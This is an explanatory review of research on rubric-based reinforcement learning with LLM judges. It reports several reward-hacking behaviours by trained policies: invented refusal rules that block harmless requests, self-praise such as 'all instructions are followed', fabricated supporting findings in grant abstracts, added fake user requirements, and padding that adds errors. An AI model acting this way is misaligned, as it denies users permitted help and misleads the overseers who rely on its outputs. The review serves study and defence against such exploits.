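In the last experiment, the policy wrote abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health from their titles alone. Biomedical researchers saw each one next to the real abstract and tried to identify the generated one. They picked the wrong one 55 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for abstracts the policy wrote before training and 37 per cent for abstracts by GPT-5.6 Sol.

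But a proposal can resemble a funded one without being good. As training went on, the abstracts cited preliminary findings to support their hypotheses. The policy had no such findings, so it must have made them up, and the judge rewarded it for making them convincing.

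## When the policy learns to exploit the judge

A judge that is accurate on a fixed set of answers may not stay accurate during training, because the policy's answers change. Even when the rubric is sound, the policy can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

### Measuring undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same policy once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, on both medical and science prompts. To separate real improvement from the judge's mistakes, the researchers compared checkpoints (saved versions of the policy) 25 training steps apart on 300 test prompts per field. They looked only at newly credited criteria, those that the training judge marks as met now but did not at the previous checkpoint:

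exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the judge newly credits a diagnosis worth 5 points, a follow-up test worth 3 and a headed list worth 1. If the test is the only one that every panel member rejects, the exploitation rate is 3/9, or 33 per cent. A criterion that even one panel member accepts does not count as exploited, so the researchers treat their figures as lower bounds.

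| Training judge | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Because the rate is a share of new credit, it also rises when genuine improvements run out, which seems to be part of what happened. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's average reward climbed from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training reward kept rising. With more capable policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points, although the panel gave their answers higher scores.

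HealthBench scores, which came from neither the training judge nor the panel, show the same split between the two medical runs:

| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

Training with the weak judge improved the policy for the first 200 steps, then slightly harmed it. Mahmoud and colleagues say the policy lost a quarter of its earlier gain after step 200, but the loss is about a fifth according to their printed scores. The policy still finished well above its starting point.

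### What the judge wrongly accepts

The four runs produced 53,447 cases of undeserved credit. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the explanations from the training judge and the panel and described in one sentence what the judge had failed to enforce. The researchers grouped these descriptions into three types of error. For the patient who asks about iron tablets, they might look like this:

- Part of a compound criterion (36.0 per cent of cases). The criterion requires three side effects with an explanation of each, and the judge accepts a bare list.
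- The unstated taken as stated (34.6 per cent). The criterion requires a warning against taking the tablets with milk. The answer says to take them with water, and the judge infers the warning.
- A loose topical match (29.4 per cent). The criterion requires the answer to say that vitamin C helps the body absorb iron, and the judge accepts a remark that diet affects absorption.

The grading prompt already told the judge to mark a criterion as met only if the answer satisfied every part of it, so this instruction is not enough by itself. Splitting compound criteria would remove some of the first type but would not help with the other two.

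The weak judge gave undeserved credit about seven times as often as the strong one, yet the mix of errors was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that the errors come from the task of checking rubrics and not from the weaknesses of one model. The rubrics may also contribute, since both judges graded criteria from the same collection.

One remedy is a stronger judge, but GPT-OSS-120B costs substantially more to run than GPT-4o-mini, and a frontier model costs even more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini per input token and 25 times as much per output token. If both models used the same number of tokens, grading that costs $1,000 with GPT-4o-mini would cost at least $20,000 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Developers can instead train with the cheap judge and occasionally check the results with the expensive one to decide when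 to stop training, but these checks don't change the reward.

### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no second judge, the self-internalization gap. It measures how differently the policy writes when it can see the rubric. The software puts the rubric into the policy's instructions, samples ten answers to each of 300 prompts, and computes the probability of every token in those answers twice, once with the rubric in view and once with only the prompt:

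gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with the rubric)

Suppose the average is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it. The gap is −0.3, so seeing the rubric makes a typical token about 35 per cent more probable. As the policy learns to cover the criteria without seeing them, the gap moves towards zero. If the policy learns tricks that only the judge rewards, the gap should stop closing, because those tricks do not resemble an honest attempt to follow the rubric.

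This works only if the answers the policy writes with the rubric in view stay good throughout training. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel scored them between 0.75 and 0.83. Even the untrained policy scored 0.75 when it could see the rubric, about twice the highest score it reached in training without the rubric.

The gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97 in all four runs. Two curves that rise together for most of a run will correlate strongly anyway, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's reward. The training reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint, so it gave no indication of when to stop training.

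However, the benefit was small in these runs. Across the three policy sizes trained with the weak medical judge, choosing the checkpoint with the best gap gave up at most 0.13 points of panel reward on a 100-point scale, while choosing by training reward gave up 0.45 to 1.81 points. The gap also does not show which criteria the policy is exploiting. It would not reveal a fault in the rubric either, because the ideal answer is defined as one written to the rubric.

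### Which weaknesses a policy finds

A real judge has many biases at once, so researchers can rarely tell which one a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases instead. Their test environment, CHERRL, which they introduced in June 2026, has one judge that grades by the rubric and another that only looks for a chosen feature:

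training reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has the feature, otherwise 0)

The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself, and a particular layout. The team trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two sets of prompts, one for instruction following and one for health. They dated the onset of hacking to the step at which the bonus had visibly separated the two scores and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. The policy exploited six of the eight planted biases:

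| Planted preference | Onset, instructions | Odds ratio | Onset, health | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particular words | step 116 | 1.09 | step 91 | 0.91 |
| Blessings | not exploited | – | step 68 | 1.02 |
| Layout | step 301 | 0.86 | not exploited | – |
| Self-praise | step 478 | 0.53 | step 460 | 0.57 |

The odds ratio describes the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It divides the odds that a successful answer has the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one has it. For example, the ratio would be 0.53 if 10 per cent of unsuccessful answers contained self-praise but only 5.6 per cent of successful ones did. Rewarding good answers makes such a feature rarer, so it starts at a disadvantage. Within each set of prompts, hacking began later for features with lower ratios. Each set has only three data points, but the pattern held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

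A policy also has to produce a trick at least once before the judge can reward it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) searched 174,760 answers from an untrained policy for 14 families of known tricks and found 19 examples, or about one in every 575 prompts at 16 answers per prompt. The judges in that study compare answers with a reference solution instead of a rubric, but with either kind of judge, some flaws may do no harm for a long time, and testing the judge alone cannot show which ones the policy will reach.

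After the policy found a bias, it exploited it more slowly when the rewarded feature was harder to produce. Most features spread quickly after onset, but the layout did not. When the researchers asked for each feature directly, Qwen3-4B produced the layout correctly 66 per cent of the time, compared with at least 95 per cent for the other features. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 did not speed up the spread.

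Self-praise took longest to appear but did the most damage. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after learning to praise itself. On the instruction prompts, the self-praising policy scored 23.7 on a test of following instructions, compared with 33.3 after training without a bias. But it scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard, 10.5 against 8.5, perhaps because that benchmark's judge also gives higher scores to self-praise. Moonshot AI's ban on self-praise in Kimi K2's rubrics and its check for false claims of compliance address this kind of weakness.

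Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for hacking in training logs. It receives the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the planted bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes a possible shortcut, counts how often it occurs and narrows down when it began. The best version detected hacking in all six runs, and its estimate of the onset was off from the reference by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed three of the six, which makes sense because a shortcut can look harmless until it recurs across hundreds of answers. All six runs contained hacking, so the test cannot show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

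### Scoring a different part of the rubric at each step

Many rubrics contain generic criteria, such as "well-organised", that recur from prompt to prompt. A policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary can earn those points everywhere, whatever the summary contains. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, make such shortcuts less dependable. At each training step, their software ignores a random share of a prompt's criteria, usually 30 or 50 per cent, and computes the reward from the rest:

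reward = sum of w over kept criteria that are met / sum of w over all kept criteria

The method scores all answers to a prompt on the same kept criteria, because GRPO compares those scores with one another. It adds no judge calls, and evaluation still uses the whole rubric.

On average, dropout does not change which answers the policy learns to prefer. If the software drops each criterion with probability f, an answer's expected lead over the group's mean, in points, shrinks by the factor 1 − f, and GRPO removes that factor when it divides by the standard deviation. What changes is the noise:

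variance of the lead = f(1 − f) × sum of (each criterion's contribution to the lead)²

Suppose two answers each score 4 points above the mean, one from a single criterion and the other from four criteria worth 1 point each. With f = 0.5, both have an expected lead of 2, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. The policy therefore gets a steadier signal from answers that are better on several criteria than from answers that are better on only one. The researchers offer this as intuition, not as a proven mechanism.

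They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics from RubricHub, with GPT-4o-mini as judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy on prompts outside the training data, from the hard subset of HealthBench for medicine and from ResearchQA for science. These are its average scores between steps 400 and 600, in per cent:

| Policy | Medicine, full rubric | Medicine, half dropped | Science, full rubric | Science, half dropped |
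|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 |

The 8-billion-parameter policy also got less undeserved credit when half the criteria were dropped. The share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini accepted and Sonnet rejected fell from 37.3 to 29.5 per cent in science and from 40.4 to 37.2 per cent in medicine.

The medical result is weaker than it looks. The largest gain was 3 points, for the 4-billion-parameter policy, but Yang and colleagues ran that setting twice, and the other run scored 23.1, no better than training on the full rubric. Identical set-ups can therefore differ by as much as the largest medical gain. The science gains are larger and appear at every size, but they too come from single runs.

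Dropout slows the decline but does not prevent it. In science, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 67.5 with the full rubric and then fell by 21.5 points. With half the criteria dropped, it peaked at 69.8 and fell by 16.4. Stopping the full-rubric run near its peak would have produced a much better policy than training to the end with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful when developers can't tell exactly when to stop, and it could be combined with a stopping signal such as the self-internalization gap.

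Dropping too many criteria can hurt. In medicine, dropping 60 per cent of them gave a slightly worse result than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that matters. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated a group's answers did even worse, at 27.0, perhaps because it concentrated the reward on the criteria the policy was already exploiting.

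Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method, because one copy can keep rewarding a shortcut while another is missing. If three criteria repeat the same requirement and the software drops each with probability 0.5, all three disappear only 12.5 per cent of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, which raises that figure to 50 per cent. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points across the six combinations of field and model size. The 2.8-point gain again comes from the setting with repeated runs, and averaging both runs of each method reduces it to less than 1 point.

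Random dropping has a drawback for safety. If the criterion against recommending a harmful drug is missing at half the steps, answers that recommend the drug go unpunished at those steps. Yang and colleagues suggest exempting criteria that should always count, but they have not tested this.

### Answers that deceive the stronger judge too

All these measurements rely on a stronger judge to recognise bad answers. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, March 2026) reports a case in which the judge failed to do so. Following the design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, the team at Meta and Yale used gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the team used these scores to train smaller judges based on Qwen3.

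Some of the judges wrote only a score, while others reasoned first. The reasoning judges learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold judge's. Each judge supplied the reward for training policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps.

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually hacked its reward. The training reward approached the maximum of 9 in most runs, while the gold judge's score rose at first and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold judge's score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

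How well a judge agreed with the gold judge on fixed answers did not predict which of these would happen. In this table, 100 means perfect agreement:

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's score of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | fell (reward hacking) |
| No reasoning, 14B, with rubrics written by the gold judge | 89.7 | fell (reward hacking) |
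| Reasoning, 8B, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | stayed low (reward hacking) |
| Reasoning, 8B, imitation and reinforcement learning | 89.3 | kept rising |

Rubrics raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement above that of the best reasoning judge, but policies still learned to exploit it. Longer reasoning helped. A judge trained to reason in about 43 tokens led to worse hacking than one that used 200, and policies scored best under the gold judge when the judge they trained against used about 980.

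The high scores did not mean good answers. The researchers read more than 100 answers from the most successful policy, based on Llama 3.1 8B, and found the same trick in all of them. The policy refused harmless requests, invented a rule that supposedly forbade them, and added text that presented the refusal as correct. The gold judge treated the invented rule as valid and gave these answers high scores. The judge's instructions already warned against manipulation, and rewording them several times to target this trick made no difference.

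The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative writing prompts of Arena-Hard v2, with GPT-4.1 as judge, the policy scored 89.6 per cent, slightly above DeepSeek-R1's 89.2. Another Llama policy, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, scored 90.8 on creative writing and 86.2 on hard prompts, close to the 92.4 and 86.8 of OpenAI's o3. This Llama policy had learned to add requirements to the user's request, choosing ones its answer already met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's and preferred that answer. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so it is unclear whether the same tricks would work on other companies' models.

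Liu and colleagues conclude that a smaller judge must learn from the gold judge's reasoning to produce policies that the gold judge rates highly. A more worrying explanation for the high ratings is that a smaller judge that imitates the gold judge's reasoning also picks up its weaknesses, so a trick that works on one works on the other. If so, a judge used for evaluation should not have helped to train the judge that supplies the reward. Mahmoud and colleagues' mixed panel, which had no part in training, is less exposed to this problem. Liu and colleagues recommend using several judges, updating their prompts and rubrics, and training judges on manipulative answers. Reading a sample of the answers takes far less work, and it was enough to expose the trick in this case.

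When a policy reasons before it answers, developers can also read its chain of thought, the text in which it works towards its answer. A plan to exploit the judge may appear there before it is visible in the answers. But if the reward depends on the chain of thought, training can teach the policy to write reasoning that merely looks good. OpenAI says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that its graders do not see the chain of thought. Earlier, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, graders had accidentally scored it during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis.

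## When an answer meets its rubric and gets worse

A judge can grade every criterion correctly and still give the worse answer a higher reward, because the reward reflects only what the rubric lists. A policy can raise its reward by meeting more of the criteria while its answers become longer, less focused and less accurate.

### The same judges with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this problem in their medical run with the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Their panel of three frontier models compared the trained and untrained policies' answers to 500 prompts, both with and without the rubric. Without the rubric, each model saw every pair in both orders and rated both answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities and then overall.

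The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4 per cent when judging without it. On 432 prompts, a majority vote picked a winner both with and without the rubric. The trained policy won with the rubric and lost without it on 304 of these, and the reverse happened on only 8.

| Average rating without the rubric | Untrained | Trained | Change |
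|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

On the factual correctness scale, a 5 means one or two wrong claims and a 3 means three or four, so the drop of 0.85 points means roughly one more wrong claim per answer.

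Quality fell less when the training judge was stronger. In a similar comparison covering all four training runs, the overall rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o-mini and by 0.95 with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with GPT-4o-mini and by 0.31 with GPT-OSS-120B. Even in the best case, science with GPT-OSS-120B, the trained policy won only 37.6 per cent of comparisons made without a rubric.

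The result also casts doubt on HealthBench as an outside check. The same medical run raised the policy's HealthBench score by about half. But when the panel compared answers to HealthBench prompts without using the rubrics, it preferred the untrained policy on 407 of the 718 prompts that had a clear winner both ways. The average overall rating also fell by 0.24 points.

The panel's ratings are also an imperfect measure of quality. All three raters are models with their own biases, and their instructions favour the untrained policy's shorter answers. The prompt includes a rule that an answer listing many items but getting several wrong should score below a shorter, fully accurate one. Many doctors would agree with that rule, but a more neutral prompt might have produced a smaller margin. Each model also set its own weight for conciseness in the overall rating.

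### Contents are easier to list than faults

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in what rubrics ask for. Presence-based criteria reward an answer for containing something, and absence-based criteria require it to be free of errors or unwanted content. A language model sorted the 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts, and presence-based criteria turned out to have 90.2 per cent of the weight and absence-based ones 8.6 per cent. The table shows how often the policy's answers met each kind:

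| What the criterion requires | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Named items, such as three symptoms | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A style, such as plain language | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| No unwanted content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
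| No false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

The imbalance arises because a rubric writer can list the facts, names and warnings that belong in an answer about anaemia, but not every way the answer could mislead, go off topic or be wrong. Performance on the safety disclaimer criteria improved most, and a policy can satisfy many of these by ending every answer with the same sentence.

These rubrics give half their weight to specific correct statements, such as that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy. But they rarely penalise an answer for putting a false statement next to a true one.

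The trained policy's average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The researchers extracted the factual claims from answers to 200 prompts at eight checkpoints and compared each prompt's answers across checkpoints. Pooling the prompts would have hidden the pattern, because hard prompts have both low rubric scores and many errors. As the score on presence-based criteria rose, so did the number of claims (a correlation of 0.44) and the number of wrong claims (0.20). The share of claims that were wrong did not rise with the score (−0.01). The extra errors therefore seem to come from making more claims rather than less reliable ones.

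Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. They did not test the explanation directly by training a policy on rebalanced rubrics, and they ran each configuration only once. They point out that the losses were smaller on HealthBench, where absence-based criteria make up 22.5 per cent of the weight. But the policy never trained on HealthBench's rubrics, so the balance of those rubrics cannot explain why ratings made without them fell less.

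### Three small criteria against one diagnosis

The rubric in the earlier medical example has 12 points, 5 of them for the right diagnosis. Suppose it gains three more criteria worth 1 point each: the answer should recommend rest and fluids, name two possible complications, and say when to seek urgent help. Answer B, which has the wrong diagnosis, meets all three, and the other answers meet none.

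| Answer | Right diagnosis | Reward before | Reward now | Advantage now | Reward with a gate | Advantage with a gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.667 | 8/15 = 0.533 | −0.07 | 0.533 | +0.58 |
| B | no | 0.583 | 10/15 = 0.667 | +0.52 | 0 | −0.96 |
| C | yes | 1.0 | 12/15 = 0.8 | +1.12 | 0.8 | +1.35 |
| D | no | 0.25 | 3/15 = 0.2 | −1.57 | 0 | −0.96 |

The judge made no mistake, yet B now scores higher than A. Training makes B's wrong diagnosis more likely and A's right one slightly less likely. A gate that gives zero reward to any answer with the wrong diagnosis puts A back ahead of B.

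The gate doesn't catch errors that no criterion covers. Suppose the policy adds the same three items to A, along with a false claim that the illness is contagious. The padded answer passes the gate and scores 11/15 = 0.733, compared with 8/15 = 0.533 for A. If we add a criterion of weight w that forbids false statements, A's score would be (8 + w)/(15 + w) and the padded answer's would be 11/(15 + w), so A scores higher only if w is greater than 3. A criterion against errors has to outweigh all the points the padding can add, and the judge has to detect the error.

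### How much of the blame belongs to the weighted sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same reversal and tests several explanations experimentally. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical prompts from RubricHub, using the ordinary weighted sum. They measured coverage with HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria, and appropriateness with a separate set of HealthBench criteria that physicians had agreed on. One of these criteria is that an emergency referral should be clear and not buried in text.

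Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. Judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's medical answers in 65.7 per cent of comparisons, and GPT-5.6-luna chose them in 93.6 per cent.

The reversal did not appear in writing or dialogue. Both judges almost always preferred the trained policy in writing and leaned towards it in dialogue, though GPT-5.6-luna's preference there was slight. Padding may do less harm to a story or a chat than to urgent medical advice.

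The researchers found the incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming one more relevant item, without analysing it, added 7.3 points. Recommending a needless, risky test changed the reward by only +0.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points, no more than a harmless paraphrase changed it. A policy could therefore drop the key advice, add a medical term and still get a much higher reward.

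The paper also rules out some simpler causes. Making the answers 42 per cent shorter did not change appropriateness. A stronger KL penalty restored appropriateness only by stopping the policy from learning. Fine-tuning the same model on example answers released with RubricHub raised coverage by about 9 points and appropriateness above the untrained level, which suggests that the prompts and rubrics do no harm until a policy optimises against them. However, the fine-tuned model lost almost 6 points on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

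Two changes to the scoring helped without changing the criteria. Grouping the criteria, and counting a group only if an answer meets every criterion in it, recovered a third of the lost appropriateness. Having the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40 per cent. This fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding that a single rating against the rubric trains a better policy than an explicit sum of criterion scores.

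*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* concludes that the weighted sum is at fault, not the medical criteria. Its results support a weaker claim, because most of the loss remained after either change, and an experiment that keeps the criteria fixed can't rule out that missing criteria caused the rest. The weighted-sum explanation is compatible with the one by Mahmoud and colleagues, since a rubric can both omit important faults and let small merits offset the faults it includes.

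### Self-praise and trade-offs in other training runs

Milder versions of the problem had appeared in earlier projects. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions. In early runs, the model added sentences such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the judge into giving high scores. This was partly a judging error, but the rubrics also lacked a criterion forbidding the model from assessing its own answers.

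Gains can also be uneven across tasks. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) used a large bank of prewritten rubrics to extend reinforcement learning beyond answers that a program can check. Weng and colleagues later tested the resulting policy, Rubicon-Preview, against the model it started from. Rubicon-Preview did better on several open-ended benchmarks, especially Arena-Hard v2, which a judge model scores. It did worse on IFEval and IFBench, which use programs to check whether a model follows precise instructions. The comparison cannot show whether the policy learned to please judge models or became better at open-ended tasks at the expense of following instructions.

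Style may also improve before substance. In a small training run by Rao and Callison-Burch, criteria on style, phrasing and format improved most, while some criteria on content and facts remained unmet. This is weak evidence, because the category figures come from a keyword search and only four groups of answers per checkpoint. Answers to the validation prompts became a third shorter, from 1,097 to 733 tokens, so the run did not lead to padding. However, those prompts came from AdvancedIF, whose complex instructions often limit length or forbid certain content, which may have discouraged padding.

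A policy that writes its own rubric can score highly even more easily, by setting criteria that are easy to meet. *Think-with-Rubrics* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy to write a rubric before each answer, with part of the reward for following that rubric. To keep the policy from listing only a few trivial criteria, they added a reward that is highest for ten criteria and falls to zero at five or fifteen.

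Counting criteria does not ensure that they are demanding, though. The researchers had another model use the policy's rubrics to choose the better of two answers. That model's accuracy fell from 71.7 to 68.1 per cent after the policy was trained with rewards only for meeting its own criteria and using the correct format. When the reward came from an external rubric instead, accuracy rose to 74.6 per cent. The policy trained on its own criteria still became better at following instructions, so worse rubrics did not lead to worse answers in this case.

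### Criteria and length limits against padding

The most direct remedy is to add the missing criteria. He et al. added two to every rubric. One requires a clean answer without oddities such as long self-evaluation, and the other requires a complete last sentence. They say this fully solved the problem in their experiments, and that the self-praise or excessive length returned when they removed the criteria. They give examples but no rates, so the size of the effect is unknown. They also added the criteria only after seeing the trick. Kimi K2's ban on self-praise works the same way, and neither remedy would stop a policy from learning a different phrase or habit that raises the judge's score.

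Padding is harder to describe than self-praise, and rubrics often give it little weight. Gunjal and colleagues instruct their rubric writer to include a criterion for conciseness only if brevity matters, and then only as an optional one, with less than a third of the weight of an essential criterion.

A judge may also fail to recognise padding. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash classify the length of answers in 100 synthetic conversations. The model identified 70 per cent of the answers that were too short but only 14 per cent of those that were too long. If a judge enforced a criterion against wordiness that rarely, a policy could ignore it and lose little reward.

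Li and colleagues blamed the judge when negative criteria lowered their policy's HealthBench score, but the benchmark may also have contributed. HealthBench, too, puts most of its weight (76.1 per cent) on presence-based criteria, so the score could have fallen even if the negative criteria had made the answers shorter and more accurate but somewhat less complete.

A program can enforce a length limit exactly, but a limit only rules out the longest answers. Mahmoud and colleagues capped answers at 2,000 tokens, and the average length still nearly tripled. Goel and colleagues' 750-word limit did not keep superfluous detail out of the research plans. A tighter limit forces the policy to leave things out. If the rubric gives three easy reminders as many points as one difficult follow-up test, the policy may leave out the test. This would explain why shortening the answers did not restore their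 appropriateness in the experiment with Qwen3-4B.

### Gates and groups of criteria

He and colleagues gave an answer a reward of 1 if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise. The trained model fully satisfied 58.1 per cent of the AdvancedIF rubrics, compared with 53.6 per cent when the reward was the share of criteria met and 51.4 per cent before training. The benchmark scores answers by the same all-or-nothing rule as the first reward. He and colleagues report 55.7 per cent for a mixture of the two rewards, but the three category scores they print for it average 52.8.

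An all-or-nothing reward loses even more of the graded signal than a gate on the essential criteria, because an answer that misses one criterion out of ten scores the same as one that misses nine. It also magnifies judging errors, since an answer loses the whole reward if the judge wrongly marks one criterion as unmet.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes ProRubric, a method that falls between this gate and the weighted sum. Before training, a language model sorts each prompt's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical decision, such as ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where to send the patient. An answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. The model also ends each group's description with a failure clause, such as "delaying urgent care". An answer that fails in this way gets no credit for the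 group, whatever else it contains.

Grouping criteria changes which improvements raise the reward most. Suppose a group has a hard criterion that the policy meets 10 per cent of the time and an easy one that it meets 90 per cent of the time. If the two are independent, a response earns the group's weight with probability 0.1 × 0.9. Raising the hard criterion's probability by one percentage point adds nine times as much expected reward as doing the same for the easy one. In a weighted sum with equal weights, both would add the same amount.

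ProRubric raised the 4-billion-parameter policy's appropriateness from 26.0 to 36.8 and its coverage from 32.1 to 35.0. It raised the 8-billion-parameter policy's appropriateness from 29.5 to 45.8. The fever answer shrank to 5,300 characters and met both of the physicians' criteria. In the editing test, recommending the needless test now lowered the reward by 5.8 points.

Even so, the smaller policy remained 17 points below the untrained model on appropriateness. The reward still sums the group scores, so a policy can make up for failing one group by scoring well on the others. Developers also have to name a fault in advance to write a failure clause for it, so they still face the difficulty of listing faults.

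### Checking answers without the rubric

Developers can also have judges compare the policy's answers with the untrained model's without using the rubric. This check can reveal faults that the rubric omits. In the medical run, it contradicted the rubric on 72 per cent of the prompts with a clear winner, a problem that neither the training reward nor the HealthBench score had revealed. If three judges see 500 pairs in both orders, each check takes 3,000 calls, far fewer than the judging in a full training run.

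Whether training appears to have improved the answers depends heavily on the judge. On the science answers in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model 1.2 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred it 90.3 per cent of the time. This disagreement is a good reason to have experts read the answers.

A check also doesn't change the reward, so developers can use it to decide when to stop training but not how to train further. They could add an overall rating to the reward, as Weng and colleagues do, but the policy can then learn to exploit the rating too, as Liu and colleagues' policies did.

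### Attacking the rubric before training

A developer can instead look for a rubric's gaps before the policy learns to exploit them. *RUBAS* (2026), a project on AI agent safety, compared rubrics written by three models with a version that people had revised. The revised version was generally stricter, which suggests that model-written rubrics have such gaps.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for gaps in a rubric. In its method, RubricArmor, an attacker model writes an answer that has a serious fault but should get full marks under the current rubric. If the judge gives it full marks and a separate quality judge confirms the fault, a repair model revises the rubric. The software accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer model finds the other valid criteria intact. The process runs for at most seven rounds.

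In one example from RubricArmor, the user asks for the capital of France, and the rubric checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that names Paris but puts it in Asia gets full marks, so the repair adds a check on the location. Chasing the Tail and OnlineRubrics also revise rubrics by studying answers, but the answers they study are meant to be good, whereas RubricArmor uses an attacker model to produce answers meant to exploit the rubric.

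The researchers measured how often each kind of rubric gave the better of two answers the higher score, on nine sets of answer pairs. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote all the rubrics, and GPT-4.1-mini applied them:

| How the model made the rubric | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 70.1% |
| Attacker only describes possible faults | 71.7% |
| Attacker writes a passing answer without a deliberate fault | 72.8% |
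| Chasing the Tail | 74.0% |
| Full RubricArmor | 77.1% |

Most of the gain requires both parts of the attack, a concrete answer and a deliberate, confirmed fault. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria, so the repairs mainly made existing criteria more precise. The gain also depends on which model writes the rubrics. On JudgeBench, it was 11.5 points with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but only 0.9 with GLM-5.1, whose first drafts were already much better.

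The team then trained three policies with GRPO on rubrics for 2,000 real chat prompts. RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with a correction for length so that a longer answer has no advantage:

| Policy | Before training | Rubric from the prompt alone | Best competing method | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
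| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.6% | 18.2% | 22.8% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9% | 30.2% | 32.4% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0% | 41.7% | 42.2% | 42.4% |

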